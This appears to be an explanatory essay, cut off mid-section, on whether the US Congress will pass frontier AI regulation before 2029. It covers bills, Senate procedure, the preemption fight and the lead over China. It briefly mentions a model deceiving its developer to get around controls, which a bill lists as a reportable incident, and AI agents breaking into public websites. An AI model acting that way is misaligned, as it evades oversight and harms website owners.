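# Will the United States regulate frontier AI before 2029, and can AI companies govern themselves if it does not?

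## What would count as federal AI regulation before 2029?

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Their models write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and answer questions for the general public. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. The United States regulates medicines and aircraft, which also carry serious risks, through statutes and specialised agencies, but as of December 2026 it has no comparable federal statute for frontier AI.

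The companies therefore mostly govern themselves, apart from some state laws. Self-governance means that a company sets, checks and enforces its own rules, alone or with its rivals. Companies usually do this through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no statute required them to make. Many of these promises appear in a company's safety framework, its published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The White House Accord, an AI safety agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also a voluntary commitment, despite the president's signature. Auditors, insurers and standards organisations can add outside oversight, known as private governance, but a company can generally decline it unless a law or contract requires it.

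Whether Congress will adopt firmer regulation before 2029 depends partly on what counts as regulation. Under a loose enough definition, Congress has already regulated AI. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

### The kinds of AI law

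The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers "digital forgeries", which are fakes made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the image shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. Online platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal ban took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). When that year ended in May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal rule, announced that it was monitoring compliance (FTC, 2026).

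The Act is a binding federal statute that names artificial intelligence in its text, but its duties fall on the person who publishes the image and the platform that hosts it. It does not require a company that trains an image model to test the model, describe its risks or hold it back. Meta must comply because it runs Facebook, and would have to comply even if it had never trained a model. If narrow statutes like this one count, the answer to the question about 2029 is already yes, but we learn very little about frontier AI from that answer.

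A disclosure law would require AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, as California's SB 53 does at the state level. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a set of commentaries from a legal research group, includes mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the "light-touch" measures that Congress might consider. Under a pure disclosure law, a company with a poor safety plan could still release its model as long as it published the plan and described it truthfully, so the pressure to improve would come from people who read the plan.

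A testing law goes further by requiring developers to submit their models to outside evaluation or audit. The government already has a body that evaluates AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). LawAI suggests that Congress could write CAISI into statute and fund it. That alone would not be a testing law, because developers might still be free to refuse evaluation.

An approval law lets government block or delay a model's release. The closest comparison is the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. People have proposed similar licensing for frontier AI, which LawAI thinks is probably a bad idea. Approval is the only one of these powers that would let an official stop a dangerous release in advance over the developer's objection. It could also do a company the most harm if the official is slow or wrong.

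Preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject, can accompany federal rules or stand alone. The statute that governs medical devices bars states from adding requirements different from the federal ones, but as part of a detailed federal scheme. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium that, as LawAI describes it, would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI, without replacing those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a softened version. Later drafts have tended to offer something in exchange. A bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 paired a three-year preemption with codifying existing federal AI programmes (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

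From here on, "federal regulation" means a binding disclosure, testing or approval law for frontier models. This excludes the TAKE IT DOWN Act and any law that only preempts the states. A bill that combines preemption with federal duties, as a compromise between the parties might well do, counts if those duties bind frontier developers. A weak federal disclosure law that preempted stronger state laws would therefore count as federal regulation, even though it could leave the companies with fewer obligations than before.

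The definition is also fairly easy to meet, since one modest disclosure law would be enough. A forecast about "federal regulation" is therefore mostly a forecast about the mildest measure on the list. Someone could reasonably think that a disclosure law has a fair chance of passing before 2029 and that an approval law has almost none.

### Statutes, executive orders and existing powers

"Law" in that definition means a statute. A bill becomes a statute when both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it or lets it take effect unsigned, or when Congress overrides a veto. A statute can impose new duties on private companies and set penalties for violating them. It normally stays in force until Congress repeals it, whoever is president.

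An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct them to use powers that Congress has already granted, sometimes in ways that bind companies, but it cannot create new powers, and the next president can cancel it without Congress. For example, President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

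Agencies can also apply existing statutes to new products without an order from the president. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, so the FTC could pursue an AI company that publishes a safety promise and then breaks it. But the FTC has no rule on what AI companies must test or publish, so it has little to enforce against a company that makes few promises.

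The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a specific duty, removal within 48 hours, and treats a breach as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can therefore enforce a precise obligation without having to argue from general principles about fairness. A frontier AI statute could work the same way and would not require a new regulator.

### How a bill becomes law

McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September 2026, but that the path might not be quick. Procedure causes much of the delay. Only a member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill, which then normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in detail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*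 (2025). The committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most of the dozens of AI bills will probably stall in committee without a vote.

A united majority in the House can usually pass what it wants. Its leaders choose which bills reach the floor and effectively control the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for contested bills. Bills with broad support take a faster route that limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids floor amendments and requires approval by two-thirds of those voting.

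The Senate has no general rule that lets a simple majority end debate and vote. Its quickest method is unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and if nobody objects, it does so without a recorded vote. One objection defeats the request. Senators often tell their leaders in advance that they will object, which is called a hold, and then nobody makes the request.

Without unanimous consent, supporters have to overcome the filibuster, which keeps most bills from reaching a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree. Sixteen senators first sign a cloture motion, which is a motion to end debate. The Senate votes on it two session days later, and if 60 senators agree, it can spend up to 30 more hours on the bill before the final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Opponents can force this process twice on the same bill, first on the motion to take it up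 and again on the bill itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains. They seldom need to make long speeches. If leaders know that 41 senators will vote against cloture, they often leave the bill off the schedule, according to the Brookings explainer *What is the Senate filibuster* (2019). The threat of a filibuster also changes the bills that do advance, because sponsors accept amendments they dislike to reach 60 votes.

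A procedure called budget reconciliation lets certain tax and spending measures pass with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The Byrd Rule restricts non-budgetary provisions in these bills, and waiving it takes 60 votes. The 2025 moratorium was proposed in a reconciliation bill, and its sponsors later tied it to federal broadband money. A duty to test AI models has no obvious effect on the budget, so it seems unlikely to qualify.

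A more promising route is to attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that Congress had enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years through 2025. Partly for that reason, members use it to carry legislation from other committees. The 2025 version was 794 pages long. The 2027 bill that the House approved on 22 July 2026 included an act on voter eligibility, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

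Attaching an AI provision to the defence bill forces a reluctant senator or president to accept the provision or reject the whole bill. The bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the provision may not survive, because negotiators from the two chambers can drop anything that only one chamber wanted when they settle on a common text. Both sides of the AI debate can use this route. In November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to use the defence bill to preempt state AI laws.

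The Senate could weaken or abolish the filibuster for legislation. Ending debate on a formal rule change would take two-thirds of the senators voting, but a simple majority can get the same result by voting to reinterpret the rule, as it did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. Neither party has yet found the votes to do this for ordinary bills (Phillips, 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*). Democrats, who will hold 56 seats from January 2027, are divided over whether to try, according to Greene (2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*).

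Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does nothing while Congress remains in session, the bill becomes law without his signature. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives when every member votes. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position before it passes a bill.

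A frontier AI bill therefore needs 60 Senate votes if the president is willing to sign it and 67 if he is determined to veto it. A coalition of 67 could already overcome a filibuster, so abolishing the filibuster would help only a bill that he would sign and that has a majority but fewer than 60 votes. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) likewise argues that reform may do little for the Democratic agenda in general before 2029, because Trump keeps the veto until then.

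### The calendar to 2029

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills expire at the end of the two-year Congress in which they were introduced, so the sponsors of any AI bill still pending then must reintroduce it and start over in committee. The 120th Congress convenes the same day and sits until 3 January 2029. President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029.

Almost the whole period therefore falls under one Congress and one president. After the last weeks of the old Congress, supporters of a federal law have two calendar years, in which they can expect at least two more annual defence bills. But 2028 is a presidential election year, and members of the House and a third of the Senate will be campaigning for much of the summer and autumn. Congress could still pass a law between the November election and the end of the year, but waiting that long is risky. If Congress adjourns before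 the president's ten days to consider a bill are up, he can in some circumstances kill the bill by not signing it (a "pocket veto"), and Congress cannot override him.

A law will count as arriving before 2029 if it completes this process by 31 December 2028, even if its duties start later, as they probably would. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms a year to prepare for its removal rule, which is a far simpler obligation than an outside evaluation of a frontier model. With a similar delay, a testing law signed in the autumn of 2028 would not bind any company until the autumn of 2029.

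## Why has Congress passed no law on frontier AI so far?

In 2025 Congress argued mainly about whether to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2026 members of both parties put more effort into binding duties for frontier developers, and by September some of their drafts were strong. But by election day, 3 November, no bill with such duties had reached a floor vote in either chamber.

### Preemption without federal rules

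The House narrowly passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill, CFO Dive reported. The freeze was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). A company that sells the same model in fifty states would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and the freeze would have left it with very few rules to follow.

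Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had to rework the freeze to resemble a budget measure. An early version required states that took money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme to pause enforcement of their AI rules (Privacy Daily, *Paul joins growing Republican Senate opposition to AI moratorium proposal*, 2025). A later version attached the condition to a $500 million infrastructure fund instead (TIME, *Senators reject 10-year ban on state-level AI regulation*). Most Democrats opposed the freeze, so Cruz could lose only a few Republicans, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee were resisting it.

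In the last weekend before the vote, Cruz tried to win Blackburn over by offering language to protect child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported. The act, which Nashville's music industry had championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Blackburn backed out. She said in a statement quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework of its own.

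Blackburn's amendment to strike the freeze passed 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates the opposition. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Cruz voted against his own proposal after the compromise collapsed, and that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the freeze. Cruz said the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had stuck with it. He may have been right, but only because the budget procedure required only a simple majority.

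Cruz then vowed to revive the freeze, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Most Democrats objected again, as did several Republican senators and governors. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for it. The bill's managers need a broad majority to pass it, so they have good reason to drop any provision that endangers that majority. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* later attributed the failure of the year's preemption effort to opposition within the Republican Party.

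The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. Democrats opposed it, and Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found that Republicans disagreed with one another about AI's effects on voters and children. Mueller's *White House doubles down on AI bill* (2026) reported Kratsios as saying that any bill had to be bipartisan to pass both houses. He had at least accepted that preemption would need Democratic votes, which meant offering Democrats something in return.

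### Three proposals with federal duties

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and explain how they assess catastrophic risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers that broke the safety requirements could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

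In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

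Seven weeks later the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It places heavier duties on larger developers. The lowest tier covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. These companies must report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they release it. They must also tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

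The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires "large" developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance every year. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test matters because a new company can spend billions on training before it sells much, and the June draft's $500 million revenue test might have missed such a company.

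The top tier covers developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. These developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill counts them as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, so the judgment would depend heavily on who the verifiers were.

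A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order and for 90 days under a final one, renewable on a new finding. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that the government would have to justify the order at a hearing and that the developer could go to court. Unlike a drug company, a developer would not need permission before each release, but the suspension power is still a limited approval law within a bill that otherwise combines disclosure and testing.

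The sponsors also narrowed the preemption. The FRONTIER Act would displace state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but not state laws on the use of AI, children or government purchasing. The summary gives no time limit, although Roll Call still described the Obernolte-Trahan measure in September as a three-year preemption. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

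Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill in the Senate but had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed terms that Senate aides and others close to the talks had described to Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The scope of that power was still under discussion.

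| | Great American AI Act (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Senate draft (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft | Referral to two House committees | Private negotiation |
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties for larger companies | Makers of the most advanced models |
| Main duties | Safety framework | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Duty of care against catastrophic risk |
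| Outside checks | Audits | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Safety tests, with disagreement over who runs them |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, plus emergency suspension of a model | Power to block a release |
| State laws | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | Preemption of state duties on catastrophic risk | Preemption of state AI laws |

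All three proposals combined federal duties with preemption, and senior Republicans were involved in each. The second and third would have let the government stop a model. So Congress had ideas, and at least one Republican was willing to propose strong powers in writing. But the strongest proposal was also the vaguest, and a term that negotiators are discussing in private is much weaker evidence of support than a bill with sponsors.

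### September on the Senate floor

In early September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten human survival. Reports of AI agents breaking into public websites added to the alarm. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described a burst of cooperation between the parties. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a bill to create a federal testing programme. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

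John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on 16 September to pass his own kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected. Paul told reporters the next day that senators would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day without hearing from the people in it, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy said he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything.

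Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill on 29 September, the day of the White House Accord. The bill, which did not yet have a number, would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger. Warner called his request "as pared down as possible", but Cruz objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

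Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily or "in a closed manner". His objection to closed lawmaking was somewhat inconsistent with his own talks, in which he and his two colleagues were negotiating over an unpublished text.

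A single objection blocked each request, so these episodes don't show how many senators opposed either bill. Each bill would have put new duties on a large industry, so an objection was nearly certain. Senators sometimes make such requests to show that they tried, or to force an opponent to object in public. It is more telling that no AI safety bill got onto the slower path through committee to a cloture vote. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in mid-September that he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote". He cited the short time available and other priorities, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

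The Cruz-Klobuchar talks were the best remaining chance, but they had stalled by the end of the month. Both senators said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz had already cancelled one markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before it left for six weeks.

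### The preemption bargain

Much of this history looks like two sides failing to agree on a trade. The large developers want a single national rule, and only Congress can give them a lasting one. Many Democrats and AI safety groups want strong federal duties, but they already have state laws to fall back on. The two sides disagree about how strong the federal duties must be and how many state laws Congress should override in return.

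The two parties need each other's votes in the Senate, which pushes them towards a trade. Republicans held 53 seats in the 119th Congress, so even a bill that all of them supported needed seven Democratic votes to end debate. A bill backed by all 47 members of the Democratic caucus needed 13 Republican votes. Under the 2025 freeze, Democrats would have given up state laws for almost nothing in return, while under Warner's bill, Republicans would have accepted federal duties without settling the question of state laws. From Cruz's position, letting Warner's bill through would have given up his main leverage, because Democrats who already had federal duties would have little reason to vote for preemption later.

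The federal offer grew from essentially nothing in 2025 to include audits and emergency orders by July 2026, and by September the Senate negotiators were discussing a general power to block releases. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, whose party's AI commission had rejected the June draft, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. This fell well short of an endorsement, but it suggests that the offer was getting closer to what Democrats would accept.

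Brad Carson, an opponent of the June draft who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current minimum standard in state law into "a federal ceiling". Stronger duties would not fully answer this objection, because states can amend their laws within a year or two when the technology changes, whereas Congress may not return to a subject for decades. A federal law that matched California's today could leave the public worse protected in 2030. A time limit on preemption, like the three years in the June draft, partly answers the objection. It would also give both parties a reason to revisit the law, though the companies would surely lobby to make preemption permanent.

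The bargain explains only part of the delay. Paul objected to the Kennedy bill over haste and harm to innovation, and he had opposed preemption the year before. The Senate negotiators also disagreed over who would test the models, a dispute that could persist even if they agreed on state law. Klobuchar said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models, while Cruz worried about giving the Commerce Department too much authority.

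Industry is also divided. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks. As more states pass frontier AI laws, companies have more to lose by going without a federal deal, so they should become willing to accept tougher terms. State laws may therefore help a federal law pass, even though conflict between the two keeps delaying it.

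### Republicans and the states

Some Republicans object to preemption partly because of federalism, the principle that states should govern themselves where the Constitution allows. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, called the 2025 vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors" and credited Blackburn with leading the defence of states' rights, WPLN reported. Blackburn also made the more practical argument on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states were protecting children and entertainers, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

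This Republican split explains well why preemption failed in 2025, when the party was trying to pass it alone. It explains less about 2026, because the three dissenters wanted different things. Hawley favoured mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Paul, who distrusts federal power, opposed both federal preemption and hurried federal rules, which makes him hard to include in any deal. Blackburn seemed open to preemption once Congress had passed federal protections for children and privacy. A bill that placed strong duties on AI developers might win over Hawley and perhaps Blackburn, and a leader with enough Democratic votes would not need Paul.

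Blackburn and Cruz clashed again on 30 September 2026, when he blocked her bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, described a long-running rift between them over how to regulate AI. Republicans therefore disagree about more than state power. Some Republican senators want new legal duties for technology companies, while others see such duties as the main danger.

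### Committees and party leaders

Committee rivalry is also a cause, though probably a weaker one. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the Cruz-Klobuchar talks and opposed trading preemption for a weak federal standard. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that she had posted her concerns about the bill on X. A Cruz-Klobuchar bill would still have to go through the committee, even though Cantwell had not helped write it.

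The rival bills also put power in different departments. Warner's bill and the FRONTIER Act would give it to Commerce, Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, and Lieu and Moran would let Homeland Security order shutdowns. The choice affects which congressional committees would oversee the new powers, but it is also a policy dispute. Trahan argued that safety work belonged in Commerce, where the public could see it, and not "inside the national security apparatus".

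Jurisdiction was probably not the main obstacle, since the FRONTIER Act should otherwise have done better. Obernolte and Trahan both sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had the primary claim to their bill. In the Senate, Thune controlled the floor schedule and Cruz the Commerce Committee's agenda, and both were personally negotiating the draft. Leaders can usually get past a dispute over jurisdiction when they badly want a bill.

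Speaker Johnson did not want a law on frontier AI. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies in September, and he warned that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. After the White House meeting on 29 September, he promised "steady hands" but no legislation. As speaker, he could keep the FRONTIER Act off the floor no matter how many members supported it. Trump's opposition to new restrictions made it easier for Johnson to wait.

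A leader could also defend the delay by arguing that the technology had made the earlier proposals obsolete. The FRONTIER Act is partly open to this criticism because officials could raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law would miss some of them. But duties to report incidents, publish plans and submit to audits do not depend on one generation of models. Obernolte and Trahan also needed only seven weeks to turn their June draft into a substantially different bill. Outdated details are a good reason to amend a bill in committee, but the committees never reached that stage.

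### Privacy and social media

Congress has failed at this kind of bargain before. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 to 2. The bill would have preempted many state privacy laws, and California's leaders objected that it was weaker than their own. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker and a Californian, did not bring it to the floor. Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak. She helped write a successor in 2024, but House Republicans cancelled the markup after their leaders objected.

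As with AI, industry wanted one national privacy rule, and the states with the strongest privacy laws did not want to give them up. The privacy bill failed while Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, so replacing the leaders who blocked AI legislation in 2026 would not remove the conflict over preemption. Democrats from California or New York would still have state laws to defend, and would have more power to do so.

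The Kids Online Safety Act would give social media platforms a duty of care towards children, much as the Senate's AI draft would give developers a duty to prevent catastrophes. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In October 2026 Senator Rand Paul, who had cast one of the three votes against it, blocked an attempt to fast-track it through the Senate. *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation* (Charles, 2026) calls the bill censorship, as its opponents do. They see a duty of care as pressure on platforms to remove lawful speech. That objection is weaker against a duty to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

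Supporters of the children's bill tend to blame lobbying. In a debate in the Congressional Record, one senator said that technology companies had spent about $20 million in a couple of months the year before and had hired one lobbyist for every six members of Congress. Lobbying may well have hurt the bill in the House, where leaders could avoid a vote. But 91 senators still supported the bill publicly, so lobbying cannot be the whole explanation.

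Congress can regulate technology despite these failures. It passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025 because the bill was narrow, had support in both parties and did not override state laws. It also passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in 2021 and 2022, which Solender points out was soon after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The alarm of September 2026 might likewise have been enough, but it came weeks before an election, and the House speaker saw no need for a law.

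A different speaker could schedule the FRONTIER Act, and a different Commerce chairman could hold the markup that Cruz put off. But Warner's request could have failed even without Cruz, because any other senator could have objected. Ending debate would also still take 60 votes. As Senate majority leader in 2023, Chuck Schumer met technology executives and lawmakers to outline an AI roadmap, but that Congress also ended without a frontier AI law.

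## Does competition with China stop the United States from regulating AI?

Speaker Johnson used China as an argument against a moratorium on AI development. Other politicians and executives have used it against much milder measures. They reason that the country that leads in AI will be richer and militarily stronger than its rivals, that safety rules slow the companies that must obey them, and that China will not slow its own companies. They conclude that American safety rules would give China the lead.

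Rules do slow American AI developers somewhat, but competition with China prevents regulation only if the United States would lose more ground than it can spare. That depends on the size of the American lead, the kind of rule and what China does in the meantime.

### Who makes the argument

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026. Trump still said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*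 (The Straits Times, 2026).

At a Senate hearing he held in May 2025 on how to win the AI race, Cruz argued that America would beat China by innovating faster, without European-style rules. Executives make the argument too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the hearing that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release. Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate panel that the government license powerful models.

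In legislative debate, the China argument featured most clearly in the 2025 fight over preempting state AI laws. That November, Trump urged Congress to override those laws through the defence bill or a separate one, and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us". His adviser David Sacks had said in June that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The argument was less prominent in the Senate clashes of September 2026, when Paul and Cruz objected mainly on other grounds.

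### Does leadership in AI decide national power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that competition with China stops the United States from regulating AI. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up enormously. He thought a country that reached superintelligence a year or two before its rivals could then have a decisive military advantage.

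In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread new technology throughout their economies, which were not always the ones that invented it. On this view, a three-month lead in developing the best model would matter little if the other country's factories and offices adopted AI faster.

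The disagreement is largely about whether AI can speed up AI research enough for a small lead to grow. If it can, even a lead of a few months is worth large sacrifices to protect. Otherwise, schools, electricity and business investment may matter more than who releases the next model first.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more immediate reason to protect the lead. He said American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is plausible because a defender with a better model can find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them. But defenders don't need a public release for that, since a law could let banks, utilities and software companies use a new model while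 officials were still testing it.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so outsiders can download and test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind.

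Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well after those 29 days as before, but the lag grows by a day each day until another open model reaches a newer score. A figure from a release date therefore shows the gap near its smallest. Earlier Chinese models were further behind at release. DeepSeek-R1, whose launch in January 2025 alarmed American investors, was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other estimates are somewhat higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, and the research group Epoch AI put it at about four months. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would close by that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks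 had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still measured a gap of three months, though on another index published by the same company.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. Companies in both countries may have stronger models that they have not released. The results also depend on the choice of test, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from every period on a single set of benchmarks. They also consider Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, capable of much of the coding and agent work behind Anthropic's growth. Three to five months is therefore a fair estimate of the American lead in publicly available models, but a much less reliable guide to what either government could get from its laboratories in an emergency.

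### What would a safety law cost?

A disclosure law would use almost none of that time, because a company can write its safety framework and incident procedures while it trains a model. The largest developers already publish frameworks.

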